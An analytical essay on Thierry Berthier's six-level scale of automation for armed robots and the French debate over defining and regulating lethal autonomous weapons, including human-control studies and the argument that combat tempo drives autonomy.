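# Thierry Berthier on lethal autonomous weapons and the French debate

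## Who Thierry Berthier is and what France means by an autonomous weapon

Lethal autonomous weapons can find a target and attack it without a person deciding on that attack. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, and still disagree about which machines the phrase covers. The French term is SALA, short for *système d'armes létal autonome*. French officials use it narrowly, so a weapon can pick its own target and open fire without counting as a SALA.

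Thierry Berthier is a French researcher who studies battlefield robots. He has proposed a six-level scale of automation for armed robots, from full remote control to a machine that nobody can switch off. He argues that the speed of robotic combat pushes armies towards more autonomy. Two French deputies used his scale in 2020 when they tried to define a SALA.

### Berthier's roles and writings

*Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, a 2020 report by Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde for the National Assembly's defence committee, lists Berthier as an associate researcher at the research centre of Saint-Cyr, the French army's officer academy. He used the same title in a March 2022 paper. The title page of *Combat de haute intensité, unités robotisées et cybersécurité*, his slides for a 2021 talk, also names him as leader of the security, AI and robotics group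 at Hub France IA, an association of French companies and researchers in AI, and as scientific director of Drones4Sec. An undated profile in Polytechnique Insights, the review of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, lists both posts and describes Drones4Sec as the European professional federation for security drones.

The professional federation's members gain when public bodies and companies buy more drones. That interest is relevant to what Berthier writes about robotic units, but it does not refute it. He holds a post at Saint-Cyr but does not speak for the army, and his 2022 paper carries a notice that it is not the army's official position.

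His work on armed autonomy fits in a short list.

- In May 2019 he published "Systèmes armés semi-autonomes : que peut apporter l'autonomie ?" ("Semi-autonomous armed systems: what can autonomy contribute?") in no. 820 of *Revue Défense Nationale*, an issue on AI and defence. It contains the table of six levels that the deputies later reprinted.
- Also in 2019, he and five co-authors, among them Gérard de Boisboissel of the same Saint-Cyr centre, wrote a paper for a conference on AI and defence in Rennes. They set out to estimate how far autonomous systems multiply the combat power of a ground combat group. Berthier cites it as the source of the metrics that go with his scale.
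- In 2021 he spoke to AFIA, the French association for artificial intelligence, about measuring high-intensity combat and about the cybersecurity of light drones. The slides quote a news item of 26 June 2021, so they are no older than that.
- The paper of March 2022, *Le combat haute intensité*, is the longest statement of his views to date. In it he defines the intensity of combat mathematically, restates the six levels and discusses swarms of robots.

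Web searches found nothing by Berthier on armed autonomy after March 2022, though they may have missed press interviews. He wrote in 2022 that he had proposed the scale in 2018, but that date is wrong. His footnote to that sentence cites the May 2019 issue, as do the deputies.

In the slides and the 2022 paper, Berthier writes about "armed systems" and their levels and does not use the term SALA. Other people, chiefly de Boisboissel and the two deputies, link his scale to the official vocabulary.

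### In, on and out of the loop

The SGR-A1, a sentry gun that South Korea has installed on its border with North Korea, illustrates these terms. It is a fixed turret that can detect a person and fire automatically.

An army could run a gun of this kind in three ways. If the gun detects someone and waits for an operator to approve the shot, the human is in the loop. If the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can interrupt it, the human is on the loop. If it fires by itself and nobody can approve or interrupt the attack, the human is out of the loop. De Ganay and Gouttefarde give remotely piloted drones as their example of the first, and the SCALP cruise missile, which can divert to a preset zone if it fails to reach its target, as their example of the second. They reserve the third for a "true" SALA, which in their view exists only in theory.

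They also find these three categories too coarse, and prefer Berthier's six levels. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of the defence ministry's strategic research institute, told them that autonomy is a continuum. French military doctrine goes further and grades each function of a weapon separately: navigation, observation, analysis of the situation, aiming, advice on whether to fire, and the decision to fire. A missile can therefore be graded as highly automated in flight but not automated at all in choosing its target.

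SALA's companion term is SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*), a lethal weapon that stays under human command while software performs some of the decision functions. The Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), which advises the armed forces minister, built its April 2021 opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, on the distinction between the two. The committee first set aside weapons that automate only low-level, non-critical functions. Among weapons that automate critical decisions, it held that SALA and SALIA differ in nature, which is a stronger claim than Jeangène Vilmer's continuum would support. De Boisboissel had earlier drawn a similar line, but between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and had placed only Berthier's top level on the autonomous side.

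### The strict definition and the Red Cross definition

By 2020 France had at least three versions of the strict definition of SALA. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, described machines that would act without any human supervision and could change the terms of their mission or even assign themselves new ones. De Ganay and Gouttefarde adopted Jeangène Vilmer's wording, under which a SALA chooses and engages a target alone, without human intervention, in a changing environment. A few pages later they gave a third definition, under which only Berthier's level L5 counts as a SALA. A weapon at that level decides on its own to fire, and humans can stop it only by physically destroying it.

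These definitions cover different weapons. A mobile robot might adapt to the terrain, pick its own targets and fire on them, while a supervisor could still switch it off. This robot fits the wording the deputies adopted, at least as long as the supervisor does nothing. It doesn't meet their L5 test because it can be switched off, and it doesn't fit Parly's description because someone supervises it. French officials apply the term in the narrower senses, so they don't count a weapon with an off switch as autonomous.

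The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a broader definition than France. Cottier (2022) starts from it in *L'Émergence des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (SALA) et leur nécessaire appréhension*, a draft report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, even if someone could have intervened, and whether or not the weapon can learn or rewrite its mission. The deputies quote a 2011 document in which the Red Cross took a narrower view, close to the French one. It associated the move from "automated" to "autonomous" with artificial intelligence and a capacity to learn and adapt.

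Applied to the sentry gun, the two definitions part ways in the middle case.

| What the gun does | Place of the human | Strict French sense | Red Cross sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a person and waits for an order to fire | In the loop | Not a SALA | Not autonomous |
| Fires by itself; an operator can interrupt it | On the loop | Not a SALA | Autonomous |
| Fires by itself; nobody can interrupt it | Out of the loop | SALA, if it also adapts to a changing environment | Autonomous |

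The deputies use the condition in the last row to exclude the real SGR-A1. De Ganay and Gouttefarde accept that the turret can shoot without human intervention, but answer that it fires only when the situation meets criteria that people programmed beforehand and that the machine cannot override. They add that it cannot move, and that experts tacitly accept mobility as another criterion. They treat Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun in the same way, as machines that respond automatically to a known threat. They knew that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI disagreed and had mapped existing weapons that he considers autonomous.

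A treaty banning SALA in the strict sense would therefore remove nothing from any arsenal, but one that used the Red Cross definition would cover weapons that armies already own, including France's, unless its drafters wrote in exceptions. The deputies note that the combat systems of French warships have an automatic missile-defence mode, which assigns weapons to targets, recalculates as the threat changes and fires within a fraction of a second. Under the French definition this is a long-familiar kind of automation, but it seems to meet the Red Cross definition because no human picks the incoming missile that the ship shoots at.

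De Ganay and Gouttefarde present a choice between their own restrictive definition and an "extensive" one that covers every armed robot, even a drone under remote control. They attribute the extensive definition to most of civil society, particularly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a ban. But the coalition's own French text, *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (Campagne contre les robots tueurs, 2018), defines killer robots as systems that, once activated, can choose and attack a target without human control, which excludes remotely piloted drones. The campaigners also agreed with the French government that fully autonomous systems did not exist yet. The serious rival to the French definition is the Red Cross one, which has no separate place in the deputies' two-way split.

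### The official position up to 2020

Parly presented the government's strategy for military AI at Saclay on 5 April 2019. In her speech, *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (Parly, 2019), she said that France refuses to leave life-or-death decisions to a machine that acts fully autonomously and escapes all human control. She argued that such weapons contradict French principles and have no operational value for a state whose armies respect international law, and said that France would not deploy them.

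Parly's refusal was firm, but it applied to weapons that, by her own account, were not on any battlefield. For weapons with less autonomy, she set three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of commanders. Whatever their degree of automation "or even autonomy", French weapons would stay subordinate to human command. By this she meant that people define and approve the rules under which the weapons operate and engage, and exercise sufficient control over deployed weapons. People can set the rules before any target appears, but control over a deployed weapon depends on how they supervise it in use. Parly did not specify how much control is sufficient, and she did not ask for a human decision on each shot.

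In the same speech, Parly promised 100 million euros a year for AI from 2019 to 2025 and announced the ethics committee. She also accepted an argument based on speed, but only for cyberspace, saying that human action alone would be too slow against "high-frequency" cyberattacks.

On a treaty the government was cool. In a written answer to a deputy, which the Assemblée nationale published, it held that opening immediate talks on a ban would not be the right response. Parly wanted discussion to continue within the CCW, as the only forum she considered universal, credible and effective. (France has since voted for the UN resolution on SALA that Austria and other states brought in 2024, according to a later answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale.)

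De Ganay and Gouttefarde filed their report on 22 July 2020, after about thirty hearings over nearly seven months. They list Berthier among the people they questioned by video link, along with two lawyers from the Red Cross's arms unit. Human Rights Watch sent a written contribution for the campaign. Some witnesses told the deputies that SALA already existed, others that they could never exist, and others that they might appear in the medium term. The deputies settled on the last of these views. They also concluded that fully autonomous weapons were of no operational interest to the armed forces for the time being, and that a preventive ban would be futile because the weapons did not exist.

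The deputies' reason is the chain of command. A commander answers for the order to fire and must be able to take back control of a machine at any moment, to cancel an order or change the rules. The specialists they consulted could imagine a weapon that allowed none of this being used only in a terrorist attack, or left behind by a retreating army to slow its enemy, much like a minefield. The deputies regard the second use as outside any legal framework.

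This argument is convincing for weapons that nobody can stop, but it follows almost directly from the definition and has little bearing on weapons that fire by themselves under supervision. The deputies are less settled on those. They insist that a commander could never hand the decision to fire to an autonomous system. Yet they quote de Boisboissel's forecast that lethal weapons with supervised autonomy in that decision will inevitably appear in the coming decades, because they react faster than people, cope with saturation attacks and do not tire. The deputies themselves judge that the essential question concerns relatively autonomous weapons, which can bring strategic superiority, rather than fully autonomous ones.

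Bastien Lachaud, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise and a member of the same mission, pressed this point in an annex. He warned that a definition restricted to machines that keep humans out of the loop should not lead France to neglect how gravely the wider family of weapons could be misused. He also thought it contradictory to call for limits on SALA while promoting military AI research. His colleagues had openly said they wanted a rigorous definition because they feared that, without one, the dispute over SALA could put the development of AI for defence in general at risk.

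In one of the report's main statements on command, Berthier told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that no military leader in any army would accept having no control over a machine at his disposal. He defined control as being able to decide and frame the objectives assigned to the machine. A commander could keep that kind of control and still leave the choice of target and the moment of firing to the robot.

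## Berthier's six levels of automation and the place of the human

At L4, the fifth of the six levels on Berthier's scale, the robot takes over both the choice of target and the decision to fire, though a person can still switch it off. Below L4, the levels differ in how much of the work before the shot the robot does. L5 differs from L4 only in that a person can no longer switch the robot off.

### The six levels

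Berthier presents the scale as a grid covering the operator, movement, detection, target acquisition and the weapon. The table below rearranges it by level.

| Level | Who moves the robot | Who detects | Who selects the target | Who fires | What the human can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: fully remote-controlled | The operator | The operator, from what the sensors send back | The operator | The operator | Everything |
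| L1: copies the operator | The robot, reproducing the operator's movements | The operator; the robot's sensors pick up the same objects | The operator, through a weapon sight linked to the robot's | The robot, if and only if the operator fires at that target | Hold fire, so that the robot does too |
| L2: semi-autonomous in movement and detection | The robot, on a route plan from the operator | The robot | The operator, from the robot's suggestions | The robot, once the operator authorises it | Set the route, define the targets, refuse the shot |
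| L3: autonomous, subject to authorisation to fire | The robot | The robot | The robot proposes a target | The robot, once the operator authorises it | Authorise or refuse the shot |
| L4: autonomous under human supervision | The robot | The robot | The robot | The robot, by its own decision | Deactivate it and take back control |
| L5: autonomous without human supervision | The robot | The robot | The robot | The robot, by its own decision | Nothing, short of destroying it |

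The human is in the loop from L0 to L3, on the loop at L4 and out of it at L5. At L0 and L1, people operate the weapon themselves or fire the shot that the robot copies, and at L2 and L3 they approve each shot. Human control on this scale therefore comes in degrees, as a set of powers that a designer can hand over one by one. The scale is more detailed for the least disputed weapons, dividing those that need a human to fire or approve into four levels, while a single level covers every weapon that fires by itself under supervision.

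An L1 robot copies its supervisor's shots. In his 2022 paper, Berthier writes that this supervisor may be "human or system". He also places robots that follow a leader at L1, and gives Russia's Marker platform as an example of the level. If the leader is an L4 machine, its L1 followers will fire without any human decision. In that case, the level of a single robot doesn't reliably indicate how autonomous the group is.

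### A ground robot meets a vehicle

Suppose an armed ground robot on patrol comes within range of a vehicle half hidden by trees. The vehicle may be an enemy armoured car or a farmer's truck.

At L0, the operator drives the robot there, identifies the vehicle on a screen, aims and fires. At L1, the operator is armed and does the same work directly, while the robot follows, aims at the same target and fires when the operator does. If the operator at either level mistakes the truck for an armoured car, the error is human.

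At L2, the operator supplies a route and some indication of what to look for. The robot finds the best path, detects the vehicle and flags it as a possible target. The operator decides whether it is one and authorises the shot. At L3, the robot chooses its own way across the terrain and presents the vehicle as a target it has already recognised. The operator only has to say yes or no. The operator has the same formal power over the shot at both levels, but the L2 operator helps to establish what the vehicle is, while the L3 operator responds to the robot's identification.

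At L4, the robot classifies the vehicle as hostile and fires without requesting approval, unless the supervisor has already deactivated it. If the vehicle is the farmer's truck, the supervisor must notice the error without a prompt and deactivate the robot before it fires. At L5, the robot moves, detects and selects in the same way, but a supervisor who notices the error cannot stop it.

### Berthier's view of L4 and L5

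Berthier compares L5 to the "Terminator" of popular imagination and sees very little operational value in it for armed forces. He considers L0 to L4 useful, though not equally mature, and suggests that L4 could suit anti-submarine operations in wartime.

Berthier dismisses the Terminator, but not all machines that decide to kill. He counts L4 among the useful levels, and an L4 robot already decides to fire. His table describes the robots at both L4 and L5 as "fully autonomous" (*pleinement autonome*), regardless of whether L4 should officially be labelled SALA or SALIA.

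Berthier doesn't explain the anti-submarine example. He does write that underwater robots need a high level of autonomy, for instance on long intelligence missions, and there are few civilians underwater to hit by mistake. But radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a supervisor may struggle to deactivate a submerged robot. This matters less if the robot works from the surface, and Berthier doesn't specify whether he means a submerged or a surface robot.

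The same difficulty arises on land and in the air. De Rochegonde (2022) writes in *Deus ex machina*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, that one advantage of autonomy is that a weapon can continue its mission after jamming cuts the link to its operator. An L4 robot that does so is at L5 while the jamming lasts. Its designers could make it stop whenever the link drops, but it would then lose this advantage.

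Berthier's assessment of the technology's maturity is now dated. He told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that all military powers, and even some non-state groups, had broadly mastered the first three levels, while the higher ones belonged to research demonstrators such as the American ship Sea Hunter. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists the Russian Lancet among deployed weapons. The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that looks for a target and crashes into it, and it reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. The paper also points out that a loitering munition may switch between strikes that a human authorises and strikes that the AI carries out alone, depending on the mission. Such a weapon has no single level, since it may operate at L3 on one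 mission and L4 on another.

### Formal and effective control

Berthier's levels rank formal powers: who may approve a shot and who may stop the machine. A person can hold such a power without being able to use it, for lack of information, attention or time. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, treats control as meaningful only if the operator has enough time to understand the incoming information and decide. An L3 operator with two seconds and a blurred image has the same formal power as one with ten minutes and a second camera. (How often combat would leave operators short of time is a separate question.)

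Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about civilian AI in *Humanwashing*. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often reassures people without telling them what the human does. They want to know what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. They think scales of automation mostly describe who acts first and whether, by default, the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction. This fairly describes the step from L3 to L4. They most harshly criticize software that makes decisions about people, and they accept that robots have real control loops, with sensor data flowing one way and commands the other. The word "loop" therefore suits Berthier's machines, but the questions about the person still apply.

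One reason approval can fail is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

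In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in trials where the advice was wrong. Training may explain the gap, but the study could not prove it, and the public had taken the test three years before the cadets.

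The result is mildly encouraging for L2 and L3, since trained people rejected most of the machine's errors. But the cadets had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an L3 operator sees the robot's proposal first, which probably makes agreement easier. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more such errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An L3 robot that is nearly always right could therefore lead its operator to stop checking.

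The experiment is less reassuring about L4. It measured errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, but an L4 supervisor is there to avoid errors of omission, in which people fail to act because nothing prompted them. The experiment could not measure those. In the example of the farmer's truck, the robot seems to be working normally and gives the supervisor no proposal to refuse.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under stress. In their experiment, they report aversion in about 44% of trials for cadets and 45% for the public. These figures are hard to interpret because the number of trials suggests that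 they include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Even so, the *Vincennes* case illustrates that leaving the decision to fire to a human does not guarantee a better decision. A commander may still want human approval at L3 so that someone is accountable for the shot.

Operators also depend on the robot's sensors. Berthier warns that an enemy can deceive the image-recognition and machine-learning components of robots at every level from L1 to L5. Robots can also make mistakes without an enemy's interference. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. If the L3 operator sees the truck only through the robot, the operator may see the same false picture and approve it in good faith.

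All this narrows the gap between neighbouring levels. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between a human on the loop and a human out of it as generally one of degree, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than the machine. If a robot fires a fraction of a second after it detects something, a person with an off switch can only prevent the shots after the first. De Ganay and Gouttefarde base their whole definition of a SALA on this difference, which they place between L4 and L5.

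### Measuring more than the off switch

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score for "meaningful human control" (MHC) that covers what Berthier's levels leave out. It rates a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions: how well the state deploying it understands the system and can predict its actions, override them, intervene in time and audit decisions afterwards. The overall score is a weighted sum, MHC(w) = Σ w_d × score_d(w), in which the weights w_d add up to 1. The score for time is 0 if an action becomes visible and irreversible at the same moment, and 1 if hours pass between the two.

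Override has the largest weight, 0.30, and is the dimension closest to Berthier's distinction between L4 and L5. An L4 robot with a perfect off switch and zero on everything else would score 0.30 out of 1. One flaw in the method is that adding the scores lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another. A weapon could score well overall with a zero for time, even though an off switch is useless to someone who has no time to press it. The paper concerns cyber weapons, and its weights are based on judgement, not published measurements. Still, it shows that two L4 robots can leave their supervisors with very different amounts of control.

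Neither method records how far a weapon may travel, how long it may operate, or which targets it may attack, so a turret that guards one gate for an hour and a vehicle that searches for targets across a province for a month can both be rated L4. Yet according to *Meaningful Human Command*, the idea of meaningful human control arose from the worry that weapons might operate over a wide area for long periods without a supervisor.

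In *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*, the retired French general Sainte-Claire Deville suggests programming such limits into highly autonomous defensive robots. They would do nothing in unfamiliar situations, attack only vehicles or weapon systems, and fire only in response to fire. The second rule would protect a person on foot, and the third would protect the farmer in the truck. Either rule could matter more to these people than whether the robot is at L3 or L4. Officers who spoke to de Rochegonde described a similar arrangement, in which commanders validate a group of targets beforehand and the weapon picks one of them.

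Berthier's own example, "anti-submarine operations in wartime", depends on limits of this kind. It specifies a type of target, an environment and a period, none of which is part of his definition of L4.

### What the scale does well, and French doctrine

Still, the scale makes vague assurances easier to question. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, a 2026 summary of a French Senate report, describes the partly autonomous weapons France already uses as under human control. That phrase could describe Berthier's supervised robots at any level up to L4, so a deputy or journalist can ask which level is meant, and in particular whether a person approves each shot. An engineer can answer from the weapon's design, without a theory of autonomy.

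The scale is also clearer than some official terms. Sainte-Claire Deville reports that a French joint concept paper of July 2018 divides automated systems into supervised, semi-autonomous and autonomous ones. The paper does not count remotely operated systems as automated, so its categories exclude L0. In the paper, a "semi-autonomous" system carries out its tasks without human intervention beyond the initial programming. That is closer to Berthier's L4 than to his L2, which he calls semi-autonomous.

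French doctrine's other method, which grades each function separately, is more flexible than Berthier's levels. His levels assume that a robot that decides when to fire also decides where to go. The South Korean sentry gun does not fit this assumption, since it can fire as an L4 system does but cannot move. Under the French method, one would grade its decision to fire as highly automated and leave navigation blank. Berthier's original grid allows much the same thing if each component is read separately. It also covers the power to switch the weapon off, which is missing from the functions that de Ganay and Gouttefarde list.

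## The argument that combat tempo will spread autonomy

Berthier expects armies to hand more decisions to robots because combat is becoming too fast for people. His 2022 paper contains a formula for the intensity of a battle and a scenario in which thousands of drones attack a fleet at once. The formula measures how much fighting takes place in a given area and period, so only the scenario is about how quickly people must decide.

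### Measuring intensity

Berthier thinks the phrase "high-intensity combat" means little without a scale, so he builds one. He takes a cube of space and a period of time and lists everything that both sides do inside them. The list includes rounds, shells and drones, but also jamming, cyberattacks and psychological operations. Each activity i has a quantity a_i and a weight p_i, which stands for its power. The "energy" of the fight is the weighted sum:

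E = Σ p_i × a_i

In his slides, Berthier defines intensity as energy E divided by space and duration T. He gives one formula for the cube's volume V, I = E / (V × T), and another for the surface S that the cube covers on a map, J = E / (S × T).

Suppose two armies carry out 100 drone strikes, each with a weight of 5, and fire 400 shells, each with a weight of 2. The energy is 500 + 800 = 1,300. If the fighting covers 4 square kilometres and lasts ten hours, the intensity is 32.5 per square kilometre per hour. If the same strikes and shelling take only one hour, it is 325.

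The result depends on the weights, which Berthier doesn't calibrate. With a weight of 5 for each shell, the energy in the example would be 2,500. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the box. Berthier suggests two historical battles that could be measured, Gergovia (52 BC) in a square with 5 km sides and Borghetto (1796) in one with 40 km sides, but he computes no value for either. Over a day, Borghetto would need 64 times as much weighted activity as Gergovia to reach the same intensity per square kilometre.

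The formula has no term for the people who decide, which is the main gap in the argument about speed. In the one-hour version of the example, a single officer who had to approve all 100 drone strikes would have 36 seconds for each, and ten officers sharing the work would have six minutes, but the intensity is 325 in both cases. To show that humans are too slow, Berthier would also need the number of decisions, the number of people available and the time each decision takes.

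The measure could still help test his argument. Berthier splits intensity by type of weapon and by level of automation, with a separate figure for robots at each level from L0 to L5. With real data, a researcher could check whether L4 robots do a growing share of the fighting as total intensity rises. Berthier proposes these categories for simulations but supplies no data.

### The steps of the argument

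Berthier first raises speed when he discusses swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate through simple shared rules. He takes the idea from Craig Reynolds, who showed in 1986 that three rules are enough to reproduce flocking: keep a minimum distance from your neighbours, match their average heading and speed, and stay close to their average position. The drones in a light show don't form a swarm in this sense, because a computer on the ground directs each of them. Berthier describes a military swarm as one that an operator sends to the right area, where the drones can carry out the rest of the mission themselves.

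The argument from swarms to autonomy has four steps, and Berthier states only the first and the last.

- **Swarm attacks will outpace human reactions.** Berthier writes that a mass drone attack on a naval force is liable to unfold at speeds incompatible with human reactions.
- **A side that keeps human approval of each shot will lose.** This is a reconstruction. Berthier comes closest to it in his slides, where he writes that the cybersecurity of robots and their level of automation together determine whether an operation succeeds. He does not add that the higher level wins.
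- **States will not accept losing.** This is also a reconstruction.
- **Autonomy therefore spreads.** In the last sentence of his paper, Berthier writes that the problem of countering an offensive "super swarm" is accelerating the race towards robots and autonomy.

Other authors supply the missing steps. Lambert, in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, a companion paper from the same Saint-Cyr centre, describes a race for autonomous systems driven by fast weapons and by attacks that saturate defences. Lambert thinks people could no longer face such threats even with software to help them decide. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, says more directly that in a race for speed, whoever takes the time to consult a human is in the weaker position. She is imagining a war between two great powers with equally good AI, and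 points out that recent wars have not been fought between two such sides.

### The evidence on swarms

Berthier cites a 2018 US Army study as showing that semi-autonomous swarming makes attack drones at least 50% more lethal and halves their losses. The study, *Swarm Weapons* (Williams, 2018), is a student thesis from the army's staff college. In its computer simulation, drones had 120 minutes to find and destroy 200 targets scattered over about 4,100 square kilometres while avoiding 50 threats. Each drone that attacked had a one-in-four chance of destroying its target. A mass of 1,000 drones that did not communicate destroyed 47% of the targets, while a swarm of 800 otherwise identical drones destroyed 55%.

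Neither of the 50% figures appears among Williams's results. The results imply a figure close to the one for lethality, since 110 targets for 800 drones is 46% more per drone than 94 targets for 1,000. The figure for losses is harder to derive. When the drones only searched for targets without attacking, Williams found that the swarm's survival rate was 9% higher and that it lost 220 aircraft. If 800 flew, each drone's risk of loss fell by a quarter at most. Both 50% figures appear in nearly the same words as Berthier's in a press article, *What Are Drone Swarms And Why Does Every Military Suddenly Want One?*, so he may have taken them from journalism.

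Berthier's carrier scenario is a planning hypothesis. He says the US Navy is "very seriously" studying an attack on an aircraft carrier by 10,000 explosive drones in the air, on the surface and under water. His slides put the number at 10,000 to 50,000. The document he cites comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School and, judging by its title, is about countering such swarms. A navy may sensibly prepare for an attack that nobody can yet carry out. The navy's own tests have been far smaller. The Droning Company, a trade site, mentions one with 30 drones in 2017.

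Berthier also reports that recent studies by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggested that swarms of tens of thousands of small drones would be technically feasible in 2025, but he doesn't cite the studies. He then says that DARPA programme managers think such swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, citing a Forbes article. But the article's opening, reproduced in AviationPros' *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, credits that argument to Zak Kallenborn, an analyst writing for a US Air Force research centre.

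The swarms reported from the battlefield in 2025 were much smaller. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Ukrainian units that had used AI-powered swarms of three to eight drones more than 100 times. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) reports that the retired admiral James Stavridis and the former Marine Elliot Ackerman wrote in March 2024 that drones had not yet made aircraft carriers vulnerable but soon would.

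Berthier's forecast was about feasibility, so the absence of such an attack doesn't refute it. He was also not far off on the number of drones. Ukraine uses up to 15,000 a day, according to the French Senate report *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026). But those drones are spread along the whole front and throughout the day, and they don't act as one swarm. The carrier scenario requires a similar number to converge on one place within minutes.

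### How fast people can approve targets

Suppose the carrier's defenders must approve fire on each of 10,000 drones, and each approval takes five seconds. One person would need 13.9 hours, and a hundred people sharing the work would need 8.3 minutes. Drones flying at 180 km/h cover 25 km in 8.3 minutes, so if the ships detected the attack at that distance, the last approvals would come as the drones arrived.

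This is enough to prevent a small crew from approving each shot. A larger crew might just keep up, but five seconds leaves little time for judgement. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, had a few tens of seconds to validate a target. She argues that such pressure leads people to accept the machine's recommendations almost automatically.

But people can also approve targets in groups. A captain could authorise the ships' guns to fire on any uncrewed craft that comes within 10 km during the next half hour. That takes one decision, whether ten drones come or 10,000. The captain still chooses the type of target, the area and the period, and can cancel the authorisation early. The guns would then be firing as an L4 system does on Berthier's scale. Tempo is therefore a good reason to move from L3 to L4 against a mass attack, but not to L5, because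 being able to switch the guns off does not slow them down unless someone does it.

Individual approval may be workable against smaller numbers. In Williams's simulation, which Berthier cites for the power of swarms, drones that found a possible target put it in a queue and waited for a person to approve it. The swarm destroyed 110 targets in two hours, or one every 65 seconds on average, though the person would also have had to reject false candidates. Williams argued that the human made the swarm more effective, because computer vision becomes less reliable when targets are hard to recognise. The simulation did not compare this swarm with one that fired without approval, so it does not show which would win.

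Approving targets is also easier than steering drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites a 2007 study that predicted nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. Williams avoided that limit by having the operator change the rules the drones followed, much as a commander gives a unit a mission without directing each soldier.

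### Defence and attack

The argument from tempo is strongest for defence. The attacker decides when the drones arrive, so the defender cannot take more time to respond. The incoming drones have no one aboard, and their approach is some evidence that they are hostile. Even so, in an article drawn from the thesis, Williams (2018) proposed a defensive swarm that would send a picture of each threat to a human for confirmation before attacking.

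An attacking army usually has more choice, because it can identify its targets beforehand and postpone a strike if it is unsure. Its targets may also be people, or vehicles among civilians, so its mistakes can do more harm. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in early 2026, in which the attackers used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to strike more than 900 targets in twelve hours, or about one every 48 seconds. No incoming swarm forced them to strike at that pace. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. That could have misled a slower staff as well, but they would have had more time to check it.

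Berthier does not separate the defensive case from the offensive one. His conclusion concerns countermeasures, which are defensive, but he mostly presents swarms as offensive weapons. He expects both attackers and defenders to try to outwit each other's algorithms in real time. This suggests how autonomy could spread from defence to attack. If a defence reacts automatically, the attacker will want drones that adapt just as fast. Yet a drone can change its route at machine speed without choosing whom to kill, because a person can fix the targets before launch.

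In the French report, Le Gleut and two other senators want France to develop ever more autonomous systems "in a defensive approach". They argue that when robots fight robots, the issue is no longer directly the use of lethal force against people. This is reasonable for an interceptor drone over empty ground, but less so over a town, where debris can fall on people. The software that lets an interceptor pick out a hostile drone could also help an attack drone pick out a truck, so developing it for defence doesn't ensure that it will be used only for defence.

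### The record in Ukraine

Ifri's *Mapping the MilTech War* (February 2026), which draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, concluded that human operators in Ukraine retained control over lethal decisions. AI mainly processed data, helped identify targets and guided drones on the last stretch of their flight. The paper agrees with Berthier that tempo matters, and it considers a shorter decision cycle the main operational value of AI. But the Ukrainians gained that time largely by speeding up the work that comes before the decision to fire. The paper judges small teams of humans and machines more viable than autonomous swarms, given the current limits of communications and reliability.

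Drones that act alone often do so because of jamming. Le Gleut and colleagues describe a strip about 20 km wide along the front where any movement can draw fire within a very short time and jamming blocks almost all radio and satellite-navigation signals. The need to keep operating without a link is a separate argument for autonomy from combat tempo, and it would apply even if the operator had plenty of time to decide. Fibre-optic cables can maintain the link, though they don't help an operator who is too slow. Ifri reports that drones using these cables, which appeared in 2024, made much of the jamming ineffective.

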